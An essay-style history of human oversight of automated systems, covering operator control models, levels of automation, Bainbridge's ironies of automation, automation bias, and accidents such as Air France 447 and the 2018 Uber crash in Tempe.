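# Human in the Loop: Whether People Keep Meaningful Control of Automated Systems

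## People as part of a control loop, 1940s to 1978

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. It is now the common name for a safeguard on automation in which a person checks a machine's work, approves it or can stop it. Airlines, armies, hospitals and benefit offices rely on versions of this arrangement, as do the makers of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The safeguard works only if the person's judgement affects what the machine does. Sometimes the person has full formal power to say no, but the outcome would have been the same without them. Engineers encountered several of the reasons for this between the 1940s and 1978, while working on gun turrets, aircraft, air defence and undersea robots.

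### The operator as a component

The loop is a feedback loop, a cycle of measuring something, comparing it with a goal and correcting the difference. Someone adjusting a shower repeats this cycle every few seconds. She feels how warm the water is, compares that with the warmth she wants and turns the tap. Hot water takes a while to travel up the pipe, so if she is impatient, she makes each correction before she feels the effect of the last one. She turns the tap too far and scalds herself, then turns it back too far and freezes, even though her senses and the tap both work properly. With a thermostatic valve, she only sets a dial, and the valve does the measuring and correcting.

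The Second World War gave engineers a reason to model human operators mathematically. *The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969) traces research on tracking tasks to the problems of tank turret gunners and anti-aircraft crews, who had to keep their aim on a moving target. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a retrospective by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan (2020), credits the first works to describe an operator with the same kind of equations as a machine to Tustin in Britain in 1944 and to James, Nichols and Phillips in the United States in 1947. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener named the wider study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman.

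By the 1960s the model of the operator had a usual form. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a NASA series whose tenth volume has the title *Man in the Loop*, relates the error an operator sees to the correction the operator makes. In slightly simplified notation:

Y = K · e^(−jωτ) · (1 + jωA) / [(1 + jωB)(1 + jωN)]

Here ω is the frequency of the movement the operator is following, and j is the square root of −1. The gain K, usually between 1 and 100, is how strongly the operator reacts to an error of a given size. A, up to 2.5 seconds, represents anticipation, which means that the operator reacts to how fast the error is growing as well as to its size. B, up to 20 seconds, is a lag that smooths out quick changes, and N, commonly a tenth of a second, represents the slow response of nerves and muscles. The remaining term, e^(−jωτ), is a pure delay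 that makes the correction arrive τ seconds late without changing its size. Smith put τ at 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

Even a short delay can be enough to destroy control. Suppose an aircraft's nose bobs up and down once every 0.4 seconds and the pilot responds 0.2 seconds late. The response is half a cycle behind, so the push that should bring the nose down arrives when the nose is already down. If the push is stronger than the swing it was meant to correct, the swing grows. Real aircraft add further delays, which make slower swings dangerous too. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation. Bekey noted that the pilot can sometimes stop it by letting go of the controls and allowing the air to damp the motion.

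People mostly avoid this because practised operators adjust K, A and B without thinking when the vehicle changes. McRuer and his colleagues found in 1965 that operators adapt so well that person and machine together behave in much the same way whatever the machine is, so the two should be modelled as a pair. Sheridan reports that the best of these models predicted human responses with 95 per cent accuracy. But Smith estimated that the adjustment can take as much as 15 to 30 seconds, long enough to be catastrophic in an emergency.

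These results rest on narrow evidence from small groups of highly trained and motivated people following a moving mark on a display. The equation holds only while conditions stay steady, and it cannot predict the response to a sudden jump. It describes only the work of the eyes and hands, and Smith acknowledged that such equations gave no insight into what the person's role ought to be.

### In, on and out of the loop

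A pilot of that period was literally in the loop, because the signal passed through the pilot's body on its way to the controls. The phrase later broadened and now covers three activities. In the original sense, a person operates a machine, as in steering a car or flying a simulator. In another, a person authorises an action that a machine has prepared, such as a payment or a missile launch. Machine learning added a third, in which people supply data to train a model, for instance by labelling pictures or ranking a chatbot's answers.

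Confusing the people who help train a system with the people who authorise its actions can make the system sound better supervised than it is. Thousands of people may have labelled the pictures used to train a program that then acts without consulting anyone. They helped shape what the program does, but their part ended before it took any action, and none of them can stop it. When a company or a ministry promises a human in the loop as a safeguard, it is promising that a person will authorise what the system does.

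Three terms describe a person's role in authorising what a system does. With a human *in the loop*, the system does not act until a person decides or approves. With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, it acts with no person able to intervene in time. Cobbaert (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same boundary for AI-driven devices, defining "no control" as the user being unable to intervene "in a timely fashion". People are therefore out of the loop if nobody can reach the stop button before the damage is done.

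Smith's report explains why even a person in the loop may not matter much. A pilot is often aboard for another purpose, such as selecting a target or landing the craft, and is also given command of the automatic systems "by convention". This convention does not ensure that the pilot has what Smith said command requires, which is adequate information for judgement and adequate means to interrupt the machine. Nor does it ensure that the pilot has been monitoring a loop before taking it over, which Smith also considered necessary.

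It helps to distinguish presence, authority and influence. A person is present if they are at their post while the system runs, and has authority if the rules allow them to decide. They have influence if a different judgement on their part would have changed the outcome. *Nominal oversight* is presence and authority without influence.

Influence is hard to see from outside. A supervisor who signs a hundred payments in a day and rejects none may be signing blindly, or may be checking carefully on a day when the program made no mistakes. The two records look identical until a wrong payment comes along. A person or program without authority can also influence the result, for example by selecting which files reach the supervisor.

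### SAGE and Licklider's partnership

SAGE, the Semiautomatic Ground Environment, used this arrangement of screens and operators to defend the United States against Soviet bombers. It was the first real-time network of digital computers for a critical mission. Radar stations sent their data to direction centres. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) describes how computers there helped human operators track aircraft, identify them and, if necessary, intercept and destroy them. Under the schedule of December 1955, the US Air Force was to build 46 centres for $1.161 billion, each with two computers of 21,000 square feet, one running and one on standby. It built 22 installations. By 1962 the programme cost $2 billion a year, and the Soviet Union had invested in missiles that SAGE could not stop and that could destroy its centres.

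Historians disagree about whether SAGE would have worked. Volmar quotes Paul Edwards, who thought it would not, because an enemy could easily have jammed it. Edwards also said that the Air Force fudged its tests under combat conditions to hide the flaws. Most later verdicts have been more favourable, largely because SAGE did so much for the young computer industry, though Volmar objects that nobody could have promised those benefits beforehand. SAGE provides little evidence about human control because the mass raid never came, so nobody knows how far an operator's judgement at the console would have changed what the interceptors did.

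J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had turned to computing, wrote in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that semi-automatic systems "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal". Their operators did whatever the designers had found infeasible to automate, and were there more to help the system than to be helped by it. On this account, people stayed in the loop because the engineers could not automate everything, not because anyone had decided that human judgement was good at those points.

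Licklider wanted people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine searching, calculating, plotting and simulating that prepare a decision. His evidence was a log he had kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He had spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures and then a few seconds finding the answer.

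Licklider admitted that one man's diary is weak evidence about how people think, but his example reveals a problem he did not pursue. His scheme keeps human judgement in charge only if the preparation is neutral, and converting six incompatible measures is not obviously neutral. Somebody has to choose how to convert them, and that choice can alter the graph. A researcher who has done the conversion by hand knows which of the six curves to distrust. One who receives only the finished graph sees in seconds what it makes obvious, but may not know which curves are doubtful. Licklider had the computer present data to the operator, who would confirm that they were relevant. The operator could reject a bad item but would be unlikely to notice that a relevant one had been left out.

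Licklider also reserved rare events for people. Each unlikely situation may be too improbable to program for, but the sum of their probabilities is "often much too large to neglect", and handling them was already among the operator's most important functions. The plan depends on operators keeping the skill and attention to step in when the machine's routines don't cover a situation, and later research gave reasons to doubt that they would. Time was also a constraint. Licklider thought a company president could wait for a briefing, but it would be dangerous for a military commander to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision.

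He also did not expect this division of work to be permanent. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered their own, and estimated that the partnership might last 15 years before then, but said it could be 10 or 500.

One obstacle in Licklider's March 1960 paper has the heading "Speed Mismatch Between Men and Computers". He saw the mismatch as a question of cost. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so he argued that many users should share it. Two months later, Wiener described the same mismatch as a threat to control.

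### Wiener's argument about speed

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that a machine can produce things people did not put into it, so they cannot assume it will always stay open to human interference. His example was a checkers program. A simple version scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and plays the highest-scoring move. A learning version also periodically reviews the record of past games and works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

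The argument he built on this has four premises, which Wiener did not number but which are easy to pull out of his text:

1. The machine acts much faster than people do.
2. People may come to understand what it is doing only long after it has finished.
3. Preventing harm takes information as well as power. A person must know in time that something is going wrong.
4. The action cannot be undone.

Where all four conditions hold, people can criticise the machine, but too late to matter. Wiener explained why a working off-switch does not help by comparing an operator who lacks timely information to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves, yet cannot stand because they can no longer sense the position of their body. Control then depends on what people do before they start the machine. Wiener wrote that they had better be quite sure that the purpose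 they put into it is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He especially feared a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener's claim is conditional, so it fails in any case where one of its conditions is not met. He said that people can probably understand any machine they make sooner or later. Designers can remove the machine's speed advantage at the step that matters. For example, a program that makes millions of calculations a second can still wait a day before it sends a letter. People can sometimes check a result, such as a finished sudoku, without following how the machine reached it. Limits fixed in advance, or a second machine that monitors the first, can work where a person would be too slow, although somebody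 then has to get the second machine's purpose right as well. If an action is easy to reverse, late criticism still does some good.

Not all of Wiener's examples fully support his argument. He wrote that the checkers programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. The makers could no longer foresee the moves, but they could still end the game whenever they liked, and its outcome affected nothing else. An unpredictable machine becomes uncontrollable only when its actions have real consequences and cannot be undone, as in the launching of missiles.

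Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner has half a year and a working switch, but he doesn't know how the bottles are selling. The example suggests that Wiener's argument is stronger than his emphasis on speed implies, since an overseer with plenty of time can still fail for lack of information.

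### Ten levels of automation

During the 1970s, computers took over more of the inner loop, the moment-to-moment measuring and correcting that wartime gunners had done by hand, and people moved outside it. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define this arrangement, supervisory control, as one in which people set the starting conditions, monitor and occasionally adjust, while a computer closes the loop through its own sensors and effectors. The bather with the thermostatic valve is a supervisor in this sense.

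The best-known map of the ground between manual work and full automation came from the sea floor. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do such work alone, so some mixture of person and computer was the practical choice. Their report laid out ten possible mixtures. In paraphrase:

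| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses from the shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes the suggestion or ignores it |
| 5 | Suggests one option and carries it out on approval | Approves or withholds approval |
| 6 | Acts by itself after a waiting time | Can veto until the time runs out |
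| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program selects the case for a report | Learns of some actions |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

An imaginary clinic illustrates what changes along the way. One of its doctors is ill, so a program has to cancel 40 of the day's 120 appointments. A clerk needs about three minutes to check a patient's record. One woman on the list is booked for a routine review, but a note in her record says the visit is to follow up a worrying scan.

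At level 3, the program shows the clerk three candidates for each cancellation, and the clerk picks one. If the woman is one of the three, the clerk can open her record, find the note and pick somebody else. But the clerk can choose only from those three, so a man who could easily have waited another month keeps his slot if the program doesn't show his name.

At level 5, a human is in the loop: the program proposes cancelling the woman's visit, but cancels it only if the clerk approves. The clerk gets through 20 of the 40 proposals in an hour. The other 20 patients keep their visits, so the day will be overcrowded.

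At level 6, the clerk is on the loop and can veto cancellations but no longer has to approve them. The program announces the same 40 cancellations and carries them out in an hour unless the clerk objects. The clerk works just as hard and again checks 20 records. The 20 patients whose records the clerk doesn't open, possibly including the woman, lose appointments they would have kept at level 5.

At level 7 the clerk loses the veto. The program cancels all 40 visits, messages the patients and then sends the clerk a list. The clerk can still telephone the woman and look for another slot, but this repairs the mistake only if there is a slot and the delay has done no harm. Whether the clerk still counts as on the loop depends on whether that repair is possible. At level 10 the clerk gets no notice, and the clinic finds out about the mistake only if the woman complains.

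The level of automation does not determine how much the clerk matters. If the level 5 clerk has a button that approves all 40 proposals at once and a line of impatient people at the desk, the woman loses her appointment with a human approval on file, and the oversight is only nominal. If the level 6 clerk has a full day instead of an hour, there is time for the two hours of work needed to check every record, and the veto protects her better than the hurried approval did.

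Sheridan and Verplank seem to have seen this. Their full table ran to three pages, and at level 6 the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list that most later writers reproduce gives the person a "restricted time to veto". *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) prints both wordings, and the difference between them decides the woman's case.

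Johnson and colleagues make several criticisms of the scale, and the clinic case supports some of them. The levels are numbered as if the machine's power rose steadily, yet a computer that only fetches options may hold considerable power if it filters them and the person has no other way to know what exists. The wording of level 6 assumes that someone is always watching and can stop the machine, but the table contains no "stop" function. The table's original title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", which would cover cancelling one appointment but not running a booking office. Later researchers applied the levels to whole systems of people and machines anyway. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected.

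The scale was a sketch of the design options, and for a single step it adequately shows who has to act for something to happen. This partly answers the critics, but the scale leaves out what the person needs in order to act well. Johnson and colleagues suggest listing those needs for each step, and for an approval their list includes the reasoning behind the computer's choice and its level of confidence. In the clinic, the clerk would at least know which claim to check after seeing "routine review" beside the woman's name.

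The 1978 report predicted that as computers improved, the need for good interaction between person and computer would "increase, not diminish". Six years later, Sheridan and Hennessy described engineers as beginners at designing systems in which a person "nominally directs and oversees" what a computer controls. Government and industry were adopting such systems even though engineers knew little about how errors arose between person and computer, or how best to divide the work between them.

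## How operators became monitors in control rooms, cockpits and cars, 1983 to 2019

Five years after Sheridan and Verplank drew up their ten levels, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why supervising a machine can be harder than running it by hand. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can add to the problems with human operators that engineers hope it will remove. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft.

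### Bainbridge's ironies

A designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not automate, as Licklider had noticed in the semi-automatic systems of the 1950s. The designer does not select these tasks to suit people's strengths, and may give little thought to helping the operator do them. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

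Monitoring an automated process does not maintain the skills an operator needs to take it over. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. This loss of skill is called deskilling, and researchers now look for it among people who work with AI.

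An operator in that position may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from the corrections. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute named after Bainbridge's paper, describes how this happened on a cruise ship. The captain and his deputy had given the automatic navigation system the wrong sea state, and the ship began to wander. They raised the limit on how sharply it could turn, which silenced the alarms but made the steering worse, and then left the bridge. The officer who took over did not know about the settings. He switched to manual steering, the standard advice in an unfamiliar situation, and caused larger and larger turns. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

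Knowledge fades as well as skill, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that anyone could learn a plant's behaviour from classroom lessons alone. Most monitors in her day had run their plants by hand before automation. She reported a concern that the new systems relied on skills that the next generation of operators would never acquire.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. People who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has been monitoring and must act quickly doesn't have that time. Something has probably gone wrong, so the process may also need unusual handling. This calls for an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average, but the operator is likely to be neither.

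Experiments from 1950 showed that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch a display where very little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Some managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even a fully alert monitor may be unable to check the computer's decisions. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator can then judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor test of the computer. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". This reasoning applies only where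 the computer makes better decisions than the operator. If a plant automates to save wages, its operators might still recognise a bad decision if they had time to check.

### What she proposed

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. If a process can stop cheaply and safely, it should shut itself down. If a failure develops over several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If it takes a few seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

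Operators could keep up their skills by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that was impossible, they would need practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so the training should teach general problem-solving rather than set responses.

Bainbridge also advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Strauch gives the example of a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections, reached its limit and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots recovered and landed safely, but only after the forces of the dive had pulled the landing gear out and slowed the aircraft. Where a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, she said, the computer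 should reach them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

Each of these measures reduces the savings from automation. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training. Her argument was largely reasoning from a few studies, and not all of them favoured manual control. In one study she cited, people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

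### Losing track of the process

Researchers later gave the name "situation awareness" to much of what operators gained in that half hour before a shift. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 as knowing what is happening in a process, what that means and what is likely to happen next. SA Technologies still used these three levels in its training slides. A driver who sees brake lights ahead has the first level. Understanding that the traffic is stopping is the second, and expecting the lorry behind to have trouble stopping is the third.

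Endsley and David Kaber tested the effects of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided a simulated control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and varied which of these the computer did. Thirty people worked through the combinations, and the automation failed several times. While the automation was working, people's performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions. When it failed, they recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

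More surprisingly, situation awareness was higher when the computer chose the option. Workload was also lower. People who did not have to choose may have had more attention left for watching. The experiment does not support the rule that doing less always reduces people's awareness of the situation.

By 2014, 18 experiments had compared two or more degrees of automation, and a meta-analysis combined their results. It used a rank correlation, where +1 means that performance always improved with more automation and −1 that it always got worse. The correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand again. It was −0.29 for situation awareness, but results varied across the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, with five showing a loss, four no effect and two a gain.

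Both effects were stronger in experiments that crossed the boundary between automation that gathers and analyses information and automation that selects an action. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 in routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. In the clinic example from the discussion of the ten levels, the boundary lies between a program that summarises patients' records and one that proposes whose appointment to cancel. The −0.90 deserves caution because it comes from six experiments at most, and the method counted whether a difference was statistically significant but ignored its size. But there was no sign of a safe middle level at which automation helps in routine work and does not harm performance when it fails.

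### Following the computer

In those experiments the automation mostly failed visibly. A machine can also keep running but give wrong advice, or give no warning when it should. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite other available evidence.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early test of it in 1999. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map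 were always right.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65 per cent). Almost a quarter of the students followed all six, and one followed none.

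The students underestimated the aid but still followed it against gauges that they knew to be perfect. On average they put its accuracy at about 82 per cent, when it was right about 94 per cent of the time. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Students with the aid still did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 without it. The aid removed more errors than it introduced, but the new errors came exactly where the human check was supposed to matter. Five more correct button presses do not make up for one missed fire, so whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the errors are.

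In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several ways to reduce these errors. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did printing "Verify" beside every instruction. Telling people that they must check the aid did not significantly reduce the errors. Teaching them about automation bias cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to flag.

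Professionals, like students, can rely too much on automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which airline pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the warning system reported an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire, yet virtually all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards they said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise found complacency, the neglect of monitoring, in both experts and novices, particularly when they had to attend to other tasks, and found that simple practice did not overcome it.

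### Rare errors are easy to miss

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which creates a further problem for anyone checking a reliable machine for errors. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported an experiment in which people searched artificial images of baggage for dangerous objects. When the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of objects that people missed rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Some of these misses are slips of the hand, made when people get used to answering "nothing there" and answer too soon. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes the same pattern among players of an airport-screening game, who found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less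 than 0.15 per cent of the time.

Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare among the images they read. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the routine work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of all the images read in that period did. The 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

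The two conditions differed in setting as well as rarity, since one was real work and the other a laboratory session. Evans and colleagues replied that people should try harder with those they believe are real patients, which would have the opposite effect. They think people who seldom find anything demand stronger evidence before reporting it and stop searching sooner. This is usually sensible, because a doubtful sighting of something very rare is probably a mistake, but it is dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

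Urging people to try harder and giving them more time do little to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that had failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they had not looked at. Mixing known test targets into the work and pointing each one out afterwards did help. But the test targets had to resemble the real ones, so the method is weak against errors that nobody has seen before. Bainbridge had rejected a cruder version of this idea, which was to make a control computer fail more often to keep the operator alert. She thought the operator would stop trusting the computer. People who approve the actions of AI agents face the same kind of search, because most of those actions are harmless.

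### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain was on a rest break.

France's air accident investigators found in their 2012 final report that the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up and climbed to about 38,000 feet. The aircraft lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Recovery requires lowering the nose. The pilot mostly kept pulling it up, although the stall warning at one point sounded for 54 seconds without a break. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about the first minute after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less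 than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

The crew's position was much like the one Bainbridge had described. After hours of quiet cruising, the co-pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot, and neither had trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The equipment made the problem harder to diagnose. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the angle at which the wings met the air as invalid, which silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. Strauch also blames the number of alarms sounding at once.

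Still, other crews in similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings at high altitude and kept control. Fading skill and a sudden handover made a disaster more likely, but not inevitable.

### The Tempe crash and the moral crumple zone

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. She was "on the loop", meaning that the car drove itself and she was there to intervene if necessary.

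According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Because false alarms were common, Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre and was relying on the operator to act. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving.

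Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, and its lack of adequate measures against their complacency. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months before the crash.

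In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this distribution of blame a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her earlier examples included Air France 447 and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

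The Tempe crash fits Elish's concept only in part. Nobody could have braked in the 0.2 seconds after the warning, so judged on that interval alone, Vasquez was out of the loop. But she was free to brake before any warning, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it. She therefore had real control, and some of the blame was fair. Elish's concept better explains why so little of the blame reached the people who had programmed the pause, disabled the car's automatic braking and removed the second operator. They had also left one person to watch for rare failures in a machine that usually works, a task that research since 1950 had shown people do badly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, and a criminal charge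 against the operator deals with only the first of these.

### Safer flying and unresolved ironies

Defenders of automation can point to the accident record. When Bainbridge published her paper, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When Strauch wrote in 2017, the last fatal commercial jet accident there had happened four years earlier. He credits more reliable equipment, better procedures and training, closer oversight, and systems that warn pilots of high ground, storms and other aircraft. It is hard to say how much automation contributed to the improvement. The warning systems give pilots information but leave the flying to them, which puts these systems on the safer side of the boundary in the 2014 meta-analysis.

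The safety record shows that automation has not made flying more dangerous on balance, but it does not show that the human check works, because safety can improve while the check gets worse. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and a reviewer catches 90, so ten get through. A better machine makes ten errors, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees one and is out of practice, catches seven. Only three get through, but the improvement came entirely from the machine, since the share of errors the reviewer catches fell from 90 to 70 per cent. The weaker reviewer matters most when the machine meets conditions that its designers did not foresee and there is no other defence.

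Strauch thinks the ironies remain unresolved and will probably stay so, because no system is free of faults and the public will keep demanding a human in case something fails. He describes airliners that crashed in New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013 after pilots relied on the automatic throttle to control their speed and didn't notice that the speed was wrong. Investigators had published the lesson of the first accident long before the other two. The airline in the 2013 crash told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying, which Bainbridge had recommended 30 years earlier.

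Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, trace the problem further back, to the habit of treating a person as a component that should perform as predictably as a machine. They argue that complex systems work largely because people adapt to what designers failed to imagine, so training and procedures that suppress variation can remove the adaptation that keeps a system safe. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after software that the pilots did not know about, and so could not practise for, pushed the nose down. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no new training. Hollnagel and Dekker do not measure how often improvisation prevents accidents and how often it causes them, and the co-pilot of Air France 447 was also improvising.

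## From software that obeys commands to software that selects what people see, 1990s to 2026

Pilots and plant operators lost touch with their work because machines had taken over part of it. Computer users can lose control less noticeably, when software leaves every decision to them but selects the options they choose from. In the 1990s, interface designers disagreed about how far software should go in selecting options for people.

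### The 1997 debate

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two public debates on the subject. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended "direct manipulation", a term he coined in 1982. The user points at something on the screen, sees the result of each action within a tenth of a second and can undo it. His FilmFinder program showed about 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity. When users moved a slider to set, say, a maximum length, the longer films disappeared. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared.

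Shneiderman argued that people who can see everything notice patterns no programmer would have thought to look for. When he charted the cases of 4,700 young offenders, some odd lines looked like a bug but represented young people police had brought in on the same day in drug raids. He also thought users can take responsibility for what a program does only if they can predict and control it.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, built software agents, programs that learned a user's habits and acted without waiting for a command. These were much simpler than today's AI agents. One read ahead on the web and pointed out pages its user might like. Another could sell a second-hand CD, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9. Maes gave three reasons for using agents: the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, most new users had no training, and people with too much to do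 have to delegate. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want a mechanic to repair it.

Maes conceded that delegating means giving up some control over the details. She said that agents could not replace a good interface and that users must be able to bypass them. She had chosen tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, would do little harm. Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He accepted that adaptive methods could be useful underneath an interface, as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. One such method was collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar tastes have liked. He compared it to a computer rearranging files on its disk without the user noticing.

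That comparison is incomplete because a computer returns the same saved file however it rearranges its disk, while a recommendation program changes what appears on the screen when it adapts. A social media feed can respond immediately and predictably to every tap, as Shneiderman wanted, and still leave users with little idea why they are seeing these posts and not others. It can also meet Maes's requirement that users "must never feel out of control", because people can feel in control of a choice without knowing what the software left out. Her other requirement, that users understand what the agent does, is much harder to meet.

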